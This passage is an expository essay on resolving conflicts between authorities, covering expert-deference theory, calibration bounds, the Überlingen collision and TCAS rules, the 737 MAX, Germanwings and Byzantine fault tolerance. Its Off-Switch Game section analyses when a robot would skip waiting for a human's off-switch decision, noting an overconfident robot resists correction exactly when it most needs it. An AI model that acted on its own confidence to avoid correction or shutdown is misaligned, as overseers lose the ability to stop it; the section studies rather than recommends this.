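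In another example, both experts give a claim a probability of 80%, and the trustor ends up at 50%. Suppose a breakdown has four possible causes, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8. One engineer rules out the last cause and another rules out the first. Each is then 80% sure that the third cause is not to blame, but together they leave only the second and third, which are equally likely. Wroński and Gyenis take such examples as a sign that the framework needs an extra condition linking the experts. The examples also support Schwarz, because in both cases the surprising answer is correct. The two probabilities alone do not determine what the trustor should believe, so she must also consider how the parties' evidence fits together. She did this in the earlier calculation, where the two sources were independent and she could take either one's figure when it reported alone.

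Gallow blames the inconsistency on deferring to each forecaster separately. He finds it implausible that the trustor should believe anything other than 1/3 when both forecasters say 1/3. That is reasonable for Al and Bert, whose agreement adds little because they discuss their forecasts before announcing them, but much less reasonable for Dan and Eve. If the trustor wants to average, she has to discount each forecaster a little when she hears from him alone. In one solution Gallow offers for the friend's report, Al and Bert are equally likely to agree or disagree, and the trustor believes 1/2 when they disagree. She should then believe 5/12 on hearing 1/3 from Al alone.

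The trustor may need to discount a party's opinion only slightly. Wroński and Gyenis call this imperfect trust and measure it by how far the trustor's probability is from the party's. In one example, Al always says 20% or 80% and Bert always says 40% or 60%, so they always disagree. The trustor can follow Bert exactly if she moves Al's 20% up to 33% and his 80% down to 67%. In another example, the two parties disagree only 4% of the time, and she can follow one exactly while staying within 0.2 percentage points of the other. Someone with two advisers who seldom differ can therefore average their opinions and still trust each almost completely. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also gives a practical reason to average, which is that more elaborate methods often do worse because they fit chance patterns in past data.

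The trustor can sometimes trust both parties fully without any such adjustment, because one knows everything the other knows and more. Suppose a junior doctor who has read a patient's chart puts the chance of an illness at 50%, while a specialist who has read the chart and seen a scan puts it at 90% or 10%. The patient can believe the junior doctor if he is the only one available, and the specialist whenever she has given her estimate. This is consistent with Gallow's theorem, which applies only when both weights are above zero. Letting one party overrule the other breaks deference to the weaker one only if the two might disagree even when the weaker one's forecast is as extreme as any forecast gets, so Schwarz overgeneralizes when he claims that it always does. The controller and TCAS at Überlingen were not such a pair, since each lacked information that the other had.

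Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) object to the strict form of deference on other grounds in *Deference Done Better*. An expert may be unsure whether her own opinion is the one to follow, and someone who assumes that it is cannot also copy that doubt. Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision using her opinions instead of one's own. A trustor might well prefer each of two experts to herself in this sense, but when the experts recommend different actions, she still has to pick one.

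### How often two calibrated parties can clash

If two parties are both worth trusting, they should not contradict each other very often. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, worked out the exact limit. They consider two parties who start from the same probabilities, learn different things and revise their opinions correctly. If X and Y are their probabilities for the same event, then for any δ between 0 and 1/2:

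P(|X − Y| ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ 2δ / (1 + δ)

A small δ means a wide gap. The formula gives these limits:

| Gap between the two probabilities | Largest possible share of cases |
|---|---|
| At least 0.99 | 2% |
| At least 0.95 | 9.5% |
| At least 0.9 | 18% |
| At least 0.8 | 33% |
| At least 0.6 | 57% |

The limit jumps to 100% at a gap of 0.5, because one party may know nothing about a coin toss and always say 1/2, while the other has seen the coin and says 0 or 1.

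The parties can reach the limit for a gap of 0.9, where δ is 0.1. For example, somebody draws a ball at random from a bag of 11, of which nine are red, one is blue and one is green. One party learns only whether the ball is blue, and the other learns only whether it is green. Each must give the probability that it is red.

Suppose a ball is drawn at random from nine red balls, one blue and one green. One party checks only whether it is blue, the other checks only whether it is green, and each then states the probability that it is red. If the ball is red, both say 0.9, because each has ruled out one ball and nine of the remaining ten are red. If it is blue, the party that checks for blue says 0 and the other says 0.9. If it is green, the roles are reversed. Both parties are perfectly calibrated, because the ball is red 90% of the time when a given party says 0.9 and never when that party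 says 0. They still differ by 0.9 on 2/11 of all draws, or about 18%. Averaging their answers on those draws would mislead a listener, since it gives 0.45 for a ball that is certainly not red.

The proof of the exact limit is long, but Burdzy and Pal reproduce a short argument by the mathematician Jim Pitman for the slightly weaker limit of 2δ. In a clash this wide, one party gives the event a probability of at most δ and the other gives it at least 1 − δ, so one of them is nearly sure of the wrong outcome whether or not the event happens. A calibrated party makes this mistake in at most a fraction δ of all cases, so clashes between two calibrated parties make up at most 2δ of all cases.

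The limit is tighter for rare events. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, show that the average gap is at most 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the event happens. If 1 scan in 100 shows a tumour, two calibrated readers' probabilities can differ by only about 0.02 on average, and by 0.9 or more on at most about 2.2% of scans. The limit is looser with more parties. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, found that among *n* parties, the share of cases in which some pair differs by at least 1 − δ can be as high as *n*δ / (1 + δ), capped at 100%. For a gap of at least 0.9, that is 27% with three parties and 100% with eleven.

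A trustor can use these limits as a test even if she never learns the outcomes. If a radiologist and a diagnostic program differ by 0.9 or more on 40% of scans, at least one of them must be badly calibrated. She needs a reasonable number of cases, because even a calibrated pair at the 18% limit would differ this much nine or more times in about one of every 200 sets of 20 unrelated cases. She also has to check some of the diagnoses to find out which party is at fault, since a good radiologist and a bad program can differ this much just as often as a bad radiologist and a good program.

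The trustor can infer much less from a single disagreement. Suppose two parties always forecast either 95% or 5%. In 200 cases, they both say 95% in 90, and the event happens every time. They both say 5% in another 90, and it never happens. They disagree in the remaining 20, with each party saying 95% in ten and 5% in the other ten, and the event happens in five of each ten. For each party, the event therefore happens in 95 of the 100 cases where it says 95% and in five of the 100 where it says 5%, so both are perfectly calibrated. When they disagree, one of them is nearly sure of the wrong outcome, but the trustor can't tell which from their forecasts.

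## The view that one party should be given precedence in advance

The Tupolev's crew would not have had to reason about another crew if a precedence rule had been fixed before any conflict arose. A crew with such a rule only has to notice that two instructions conflict. People who favour such rules can admit that the preferred party is sometimes wrong and still claim that crews who follow a rule will do better over many emergencies than crews who judge each one separately.

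### Time and predictability

The first argument for a rule is that weighing the evidence takes time, and the advice may no longer work by the time the pilot follows it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that TCAS chooses an advisory by projecting a standard climb and a standard descent and picking the direction that leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft. It then projects the advisories available in that direction, such as levelling off or descending at a set rate. Every projection assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates steadily. A pilot who thinks for ten seconds and then obeys flies a manoeuvre that TCAS never evaluated. The German investigators, the BFU, similarly warned, in a passage that the FAA reproduces, that checking an advisory with the controller could use up the time needed to carry it out.

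The second argument is that other people need to know which party a crew will obey. Suppose two crews on a collision course can each follow either the controller or TCAS. They are safe if both follow the same source and collide if they follow different ones. This was roughly the situation at Überlingen, where either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. If each crew follows TCAS with probability *q*, independently of the other, the chance of a collision is 2*q*(1 − *q*). That is 50% when *q* is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and about 2% when it is 0.99. The chance is just as low if nearly every crew follows the controller. Agreeing on a source matters more than which source it is, as with choosing which side of the road to drive on.

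Partial reform can therefore do harm. If the second crew follows TCAS only 30% of the time, training the first crew to follow it always instead of half the time raises the chance of a collision from 50% to 70%. For this reason, the BFU held that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it.

This model gives no reason to prefer TCAS to the controller. A controller sees traffic that TCAS ignores and carries legal responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. But in the last half minute TCAS has advantages besides its coordination with the other aircraft. It re-evaluates the encounter every second, while European radar trackers process their data every four seconds. TCAS issues advisories only as a last resort, so each one is evidence that the controller's plan is failing. In 2002 the controller could not adjust his plan to fit the advisories, because no automatic link sent them to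 the ground.

### What the rules said in 2002

In July 2002, guidance on TCAS from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, was spread across several documents. An attachment to its technical standards warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. Its operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and added that nothing in them should stop a pilot in command from using "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. Its rules of the air made the pilot responsible for taking the action that would best avert a collision. Pilots could read these provisions together as an order to follow TCAS or as permission to decide for themselves.

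The manufacturer's guide was no clearer. It introduced TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and according to the FAA account, a reader could take this to mean that the controller always came first. But it later required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with their clearance, unless they invoked emergency authority. Each crew did what its own manual suggested. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on an American circular that the BFU considered unambiguous, while the Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS.

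A 1998 training leaflet from the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, stated in a note that a pilot who receives conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS should follow TCAS. After the collision, people disputed whether this was binding. DW quoted John Law, who managed Eurocontrol's collision avoidance programme, as saying that ICAO had sent training objectives containing this advice to all states in 1997, so Russia would have received them. Yuri Tarshin of the Russian transport ministry replied that the European training rules did not set a priority and left the decision to the main pilot. The advice Law cited did exist, but Tarshin had a case that it was not binding.

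ICAO's rules gave conflicting guidance on whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller, which the BFU blamed for the differing interpretations among national regulators and manufacturers, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported. Without a clear rule, the Russian pilots relied on habit. A Russian government spokesman, quoted in AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), explained that most domestic Russian aircraft had no TCAS, so their pilots were used to following controllers. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, thinks it was unfair of Americans to blame the Russian pilots, since American rules put TCAS first and ICAO's did not, though he is mistaken that ICAO's rules did not address the question.

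The danger was already known from a near-collision over Japan on 31 January 2001 between two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, carrying 677 people in total. A trainee controller confused the two flights and told the 747 to descend when he meant the DC-10. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. It was daylight, and the 747's captain saw the DC-10 in time to dive beneath it. The dive injured about 100 people on board. Japanese investigators asked ICAO to clarify its rules, but their report came out in July 2002, after the Überlingen collision.

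The conflict has also arisen without a trainee's mistake. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes an ATR 72 and a Boeing 737 flying towards each other in cloud at 7,000 feet. The controller, busy with another traffic conflict, was late in telling the 737 to descend. A few seconds later TCAS issued a descend advisory to the ATR, so the coordinated advisory for the 737 was to climb.

### The rule of November 2003

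Since ICAO changed its operating procedures in November 2003, pilots have had to respond to a resolution advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) traces these provisions to the recommendations from the Überlingen investigation, and reports that ICAO expects pilots to respond within five seconds to a first advisory and within 2.5 seconds to any later one. The rule still stands, and the Swiss aviation office's *Resolution advisories* (BAZL, 2025) tells pilots to obey immediately, even against air traffic control.

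The new procedures also rank machines against each other. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS, since an aircraft that is about to hit a mountain should not descend to avoid another aircraft.

The exception for danger leaves some room for judgement, which is necessary because TCAS relies on signals from other aircraft's transponders, and these can be wrong or, in principle, forged. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* cites a simulator study in which pilots faced attacks on TCAS. Crews who thought the system was malfunctioning tended to reduce it to traffic advisories only, or switch it to standby. An absolute duty to obey would have forbidden this sensible response, but a crew that wrongly suspects a fault can disable a working system in the same way.

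### How well crews obey

Pilots comply much less consistently than the rule requires. The best recent measurements come from a Eurocontrol study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). It drew on a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It used two methods to classify pilots' responses to 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

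| Response at eight seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction but too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not counted separately | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. By this measure, a third of crews did what the Tupolev's crew did. Hardly any did under Method B, which allows for five seconds of reaction time and for the limited acceleration that ICAO expects of pilots.

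The allowance matters because even a pilot who responds correctly can fail Method A. At the expected acceleration of a quarter of *g*, an aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 8.1 seconds including five seconds for the pilot to react. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues an advisory to level off, a pilot who responds correctly will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the "opposite" responses to level-off advisories were late responses of this sort. Among advisories to stop climbing, the share of responses classed as opposite fell from 42% at eight seconds to 22% at twelve and 14% at sixteen.

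Method B therefore seems the fairer test, and IATA, the airlines' association, recommends it. However, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, suggests that choosing between the methods may require data recorded on board.

Advisories to climb or descend matter most, yet even by Method B, crews fully followed only about 30% of climb advisories and 34% of descend advisories. Both aircraft at Überlingen were flying level before their advisories. In the European data, 38 level aircraft received an advisory to climb or descend. After eight seconds, two had responded fully, 11 weakly and 24 not at all, and one had gone the wrong way. Pilots sometimes disregard an advisory at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft, but this does not explain the poor compliance, which was no better at high altitude, where they are less likely to see it.

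The figures suggest that the rule has settled the direction of the response better than its speed or strength. Two thirds of the advisories called for levelling off, typically because an aircraft was climbing or descending fast towards its assigned level with another aircraft on the next level, 1,000 feet away. The crew already intended to stop at the assigned level, and Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots in this position delay their response until they reach it. If so, these crews are still following the controller's clearance and treating TCAS as a reminder.

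That habit is understandable, because crews learn to wait when an advisory seems unnecessary nine times out of ten. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) argues that a high rate of false alarms is harmful only when it combines with pilots' own preferences to produce dangerous behaviour, so designers should model how pilots will respond instead of assuming that they obey. It reports an earlier study in which 64% of pilots complied partially and 23% went the opposite way. The fall from 23% to 1% does not show that the 2003 rule succeeded, because the change from Method A to Method B alone is enough to produce a larger fall.

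The European data also contain no record of what controllers were saying, so they can't be used to determine how often crews follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so the argument that each crew must be able to count on the other applies most directly to the remaining 16%.

The rule still seems worth obeying. In encounters where the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, crews who followed a descend advisory missed the other aircraft by 393 feet on average, compared with 250 feet for those who did not respond. The one crew that went the wrong way missed by 69 feet. These averages come from 15 cases, but the results for the few climb advisories follow the same order. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* proposes to raise compliance by adding a function that lets the autopilot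 and flight director help the crew follow the advisory, which shifts some of the work from the pilot to the machine.

### Who should have the last word

TCAS instructions take precedence over the controller's, but the pilot still has to carry them out. It is harder to decide whether a machine should ever be able to act against the person in charge.

In *Aviation Automation* (1997), Charles Billings, a physician who studied cockpit automation at NASA, gave the classic argument against letting machines overrule pilots. He argued that pilots must be in command of a flight because they are responsible for its safety. It is unfair to hold them responsible for an outcome that a machine can impose on them. Letting machines overrule them is also bad engineering, because designers cannot foresee every situation and somebody has to be free to deal with the ones they missed. Billings added that pilots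 can command only if the automation behaves predictably and keeps them informed and involved. He also wanted machines to monitor humans, since humans make mistakes too.

Billings's principle fits a pilot and an autopilot better than it fits the Überlingen crew, because he put pilots in command of their flights and controllers in command of traffic, and in that cockpit the two authorities conflicted.

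In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* (2012), the engineers Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan used probability theory to defend letting a machine take over on its own when the human may not act in time.

Suppose a machine detects a danger that the human does not seem to be handling. It can act at once, or it can warn the human and leave the decision to her. Let *r* be the probability that the machine is right about the danger. Let *h* be the probability that a warned human deals with a real danger in time, and *f* the probability that she makes a needless manoeuvre after a false warning. If a missed danger and a needless manoeuvre are equally bad, the two policies have these chances of ending badly:

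- The machine acts: 1 − *r*
- The machine warns: *r*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *r*)*f*

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a human follows 20% of its false warnings. If the machine acts on its own, 10% of cases end badly. If it warns her instead and she has plenty of time, she handles 95% of real dangers and only 6.5% of cases end badly, so she should keep the decision. If she has one second, she handles 30% of real dangers and 65% of cases end badly, so the machine should act. Letting the machine act becomes the better choice when she would handle fewer than about 91% of real dangers.

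The human in this example has run out of time, though she is as competent as before. That favours a rule that gives the machine authority at the last moment when acting can still help. Many cars already work this way. They sound a warning when a collision looks likely and brake by themselves only if the driver does not react.

The result depends just as heavily on *r*. Suppose a faulty sensor raised the alarm and the machine has only a 5% chance of being right. Acting now ends badly in 95% of cases, while warning the human ends badly in about 22%, even if the human has one second. A short deadline therefore supports machine authority only when the machine is reliable in the circumstances that trigger it.

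### When the machine has to choose

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) looked at the choice of whom to trust from the machine's side. In their game, a robot is considering an action but does not know how much the human would value the result. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

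Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always knows which case it is, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 on average, because she allows every good action and blocks every bad one. The robot does better by letting her decide whether to switch it off, even though its only aim is to produce what she values.

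People make mistakes, however. If the human errs at rate *e* in both cases, the robot gains 1 when she correctly allows a good action and loses 1 when she wrongly allows a bad one:

0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.6 − *e*

Waiting beats acting only if this is more than 0.2, so *e* must be below 0.4. The human must therefore be right more than 60% of the time, which is how often the robot would be right if it went ahead. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the result is again the advice to follow the more reliable party, except that the machine is now the one following it.

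This makes the off-switch less secure than it first appears. If the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, it should wait only for a human who errs less than 5% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human. The robot may also be overconfident. Suppose it is 95% sure, but the true probability is 60% and the human errs 20% of the time. It will act and gain 0.2 on average, when waiting would have gained it 0.4. The robot is then unwilling to be corrected in the cases where it most needs correcting. A designer who wants it to defer even then has to impose deference as a rule rather than leave it to the robot's calculation.

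Higher stakes strengthen the case for caution but not always for deference. If a bad action loses 10 instead of 1, acting immediately loses 3.4 on average, so the robot's alternative to waiting is to switch off. Waiting is then better only if the human errs less than about 13% of the time. Delay also weakens the case for waiting. If it reduces the payoff by 0.3 in the original example, acting is better when the human errs more than 10% of the time.

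### The 737 MAX: a machine that overrode its pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, after a faulty sensor reading, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, described how the Lion Air pilots struggled to control the plane in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times with the trim switches on his control column, and each time MCAS pushed it down again after a pause. He then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to offset MCAS.

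In principle, the pilots could overrule MCAS by using two switches on the centre console to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault, used them and landed safely. But the airline's manuals did not mention MCAS, and the faulty sensor had set off several other warnings that competed for the pilots' attention. On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop the automatic system from trimming the nose down by pulling back on the column. MCAS would have been useless with that cut-off in place, so Boeing bypassed it, and nobody had told the pilots that this familiar way of overruling the system no longer worked.

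The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS because Boeing had issued instructions after the first crash. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew cut power to the electric trim as instructed but could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. The wheel was extremely hard to turn because the aircraft was flying very fast. The flight recorder then shows the electric trim working again, followed by one more automatic nose-down command.

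These crashes, often cited as proof that humans should have final authority, mainly support the conditions Billings set for it. Both crews had an override but still crashed, because the first did not know what they were fighting and the second lacked the strength and time to complete the override. In terms of the earlier model, Boeing had given authority to a machine whose *r* fell sharply when one sensor failed. MCAS also could not estimate the chance that it was wrong, so, like the robot without doubts, it never had a reason to wait.

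American regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the order of precedence. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and weakly enough that the pilots can always counter it by pulling the column.

### Germanwings 9525: when the pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people aboard. The captain left the cockpit at cruising altitude, and within a minute the copilot changed the altitude selected on the autopilot from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The aircraft descended steadily for about ten minutes and struck a mountainside in the Alps, killing everyone aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016) and concluded that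 the copilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

Every machine on board was under human control. The autopilot flew the descent that the copilot had selected. The ground-proximity system sounded warnings but could not pull the plane up. Controllers called repeatedly, but the copilot did not answer.

The cockpit door was designed to give precedence to whoever was inside. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required doors that intruders could not force. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code, but a person inside could refuse it and block the keypad for several minutes. The designers gave the person inside this control because they had assumed that any threat would come from the cabin, and as a result the captain could not get back in.

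To refuse the descent, the aircraft would have had to recognise it as hostile, which would have been hard for software to do at the start. Pilots descend quickly from cruising altitude when a cabin loses pressure, and a system that blocked them could kill the passengers. Suppose a pilot deliberately crashes one flight in 50 million, and a refusal system would always stop him. If one in ten wrongful refusals were fatal, the system would save lives on balance only if it wrongly refused a pilot on fewer than one flight in five million.

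A narrower power is easier to defend. A system that pulled up only near the end of the descent, when there was no innocent reason to keep flying towards the mountain, would face far fewer ambiguous cases. Inagaki and Sheridan's argument is strongest here, when there is little time left and little doubt about the danger. But the pilot would have to be unable to switch the system off, and the Lion Air crew needed to be able to switch theirs off.

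European regulators responded within days by recommending that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In 2016, they relaxed this recommendation and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments.

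## The view that systems should be built so that nobody has to choose

Many engineers would rather prevent conflicting instructions than give crews a precedence rule for choosing between them, and they regard a forced choice between two parties as a design fault. At Überlingen, a link that showed the controller the TCAS advisory would have given him a reason not to repeat his order to descend. On this view, the important mistake was putting TCAS into service without such a link, years before the flight.

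How far design can remove the need to choose whom to trust depends on the kind of failure the system must handle. Computer scientists have found the exact limit for one hard case, in which a party may tell different people different things.

### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), asked how a computer system can keep working when a faulty component sends conflicting information to different parts of it. They told the problem as a story. Several generals surround a city and can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions, whatever the traitors do:

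- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

A "traitor" can be a broken component as well as a hostile one. The first condition matters because it can be worse for the parties to follow different plans than for all of them to follow either one, as at Überlingen.

Suppose there are three generals and one is a traitor. The commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack. Lieutenant 1 asks Lieutenant 2 what order he received, and Lieutenant 2 replies that it was "retreat". Either of them could be lying:

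| The traitor | Order to Lieutenant 1 | Order to Lieutenant 2 | What Lieutenant 2 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | Retreat |
| The commander | Attack | Retreat | Retreat |

Lieutenant 1 knows only his own order and Lieutenant 2's report. These are the same in both rows, so he cannot tell whom to distrust.

If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell this case from the one in which the commander is the traitor, so he must attack in both. But when the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 is loyal, and by the same reasoning he must obey his own order to retreat. One loyal lieutenant then attacks while the other retreats, which breaks the first condition.

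Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such procedures are often wrong, and they refer readers to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) for a rigorous proof that three processors are too few to tolerate one faulty one. When that paper was published, engineers generally assumed that three were enough. Requiring only approximate agreement does not help, because three generals with one traitor still cannot guarantee both that the loyal lieutenants will attack within ten minutes of each other and that they will attack within ten minutes of the time a loyal commander chose.

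Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, each loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from him and from the other loyal lieutenant, so the traitor's report cannot change the majority. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report accurately, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same decision, whatever he told each of them.

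Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals. To see why, suppose six generals had a procedure that could cope with two traitors. Three generals could then act it out, each playing two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the procedure would still work. Three generals would then have coped with one traitor, which is impossible.

This protection is expensive. Lamport and colleagues give a formula for the number of messages, and it grows very quickly even when the number of parties is as small as possible:

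| Traitors | Parties needed | Messages in the last round, for one order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 120 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,024 |

Engineers can't reliably avoid this expense by connecting every processor to the same wire, because processors can read the same signal differently. A faulty device can send a signal halfway between a 0 and a 1, which some processors will read as 0 and others as 1.

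### What signatures change

The three generals fail because a liar can misreport an order without leaving evidence. Suppose instead that the commander signs his orders, that anyone can check a signature, and that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed. Each lieutenant then forwards the signed order itself.

If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he has only a signed order to attack and cannot forge one to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 sees one order and obeys it. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 forwards a genuine order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 has two contradictory orders with the same signature. Only the commander could have signed both, which proves he is the traitor. Lieutenant 2 has the same two orders, so both men can apply a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating when the orders conflict.

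Lieutenant 1 can now tell the two cases apart. Agreement no longer requires 3*m* + 1 parties, and Lamport and colleagues prove that the loyal lieutenants can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

However, a signed message can still be false, because the signature shows only who sent it. When the controller wrongly told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was at their two o'clock, a signature would have confirmed only that the message came from him. If the generals combine their own observations of the enemy by majority vote, the loyal ones must outnumber the traitors. With *m* traitors, that takes 2*m* + 1 generals. Pease and colleagues give the same number for a system with digital signatures.

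### Voting and common faults

Engineers often use a vote to combine sensors as well. Suppose three sensors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and nobody has to decide which sensor to believe.

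Now suppose that a common fault, such as ice, defeats the majority in 5% of cases, and that the sensors behave as before in the other 95%. The vote is then right in 0.95 × 0.972 of cases, or about 92.3%. Nearly two thirds of the remaining errors come from the common fault. Adding sensors of the same kind helps less and less, because the vote can never be right more than 95% of the time:

| Sensors | Independent errors only | With the common fault |
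|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 94.7% |

The vote is still worth having, because a single sensor is right only about 87% of the time if the common fault disables two of the three sensors at random.

The common fault also makes a split vote less reliable. Two sensors that outvote a third are right 90% of the time when errors are independent, but only about 77% of the time with the common fault. A unanimous vote is still right about 99% of the time even with the fault. A system that reports the winning answer without the margin therefore leaves out information the operator needs.

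### Two frozen sensors

On at least two flights, ice has disabled two of an airliner's three angle-of-attack sensors at once. These sensors are vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so Airbus aircraft automatically lower the nose when the angle passes a limit.

On 27 November 2008 an XL Airways A320 took off from Perpignan for checks before the airline returned it to its owner. Water had entered two of the vanes while the aircraft was being prepared for repainting, and it froze in flight. According to *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008), both vanes stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and did not move again during the flight. The crew later deliberately slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test the protection, which *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* describes as inoperative because of the ice. The aircraft stalled and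 crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that French investigators found the crew did not know the vanes were blocked.

On a Lufthansa A321 six years later, frozen vanes triggered the protection when it was not needed. The BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) describes how the aircraft left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board and three vanes of the same model. About eight minutes after take-off, vanes 1 and 2 froze at roughly 4.5 degrees. This did no harm at first, but the limit at which the protection acts falls as an aircraft flies faster, and by 08:03 it was 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. When the copilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers lowered the nose. He pulled his sidestick back up to three quarters of the way, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain then took over, pulled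 the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet.

The third vane was not frozen, but its readings had no effect. The computers compared each vane with the average of all three and would reject one that differed too much. As long as they accepted vanes 1 and 2, they used only those two. About a minute after the descent began, they rejected the third vane, the only correct one, because its readings differed from those of the frozen pair. The rejection did not cause the descent, since the computers were already relying on the frozen vanes.

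The vote then misled the people looking for the fault. The aircraft's fault display listed the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed its data. The crew did so at 08:36, saw no change and switched it back on. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that the vanes on the first two sensors might be frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off unit 2, which put the flight controls into a mode without the protection. The captain, who had held the stick more than halfway back for nearly an hour to keep the aircraft level, no longer had to. The crew landed safely at 09:49.

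No voting method could have got the right answer from those three readings alone, because two were wrong in the same way. Signatures would not have helped either, since the wrong readings did come from the two frozen vanes. Replacing one vane with a different kind of instrument would have left two identical vanes that could still freeze together and outvote it. To protect a three-way vote against a common fault, a designer has to make sure that no single cause can affect two of the sources. The same applies to a vote among language models, whose errors tend to coincide.

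Another option is for the system to stop acting when its sources disagree, as the revised 737 MAX software does. This avoids choosing a wrong reading, but it leaves the pilots without the automatic function just when the sensors are in doubt.

### Designing how a team depends on its members

A computer can compare sensors' readings by vote because they measure the same thing, but members of a team usually do different jobs, so the designer has to work out who depends on whom. In 2014 Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues proposed a method for this called coactive design. Older methods divided jobs according to whether people or machines did them better. Coactive design also considers who could help with each job, and whether the person or machine doing it needs that help.

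Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) use a version that scores every team member twice for each function, once as the performer and once as a supporter:

| Score | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Can do it without help | Can make it more efficient |
| 2 | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| 1 | Can do parts of it, but needs support | Must help for it to succeed |
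| 0 | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

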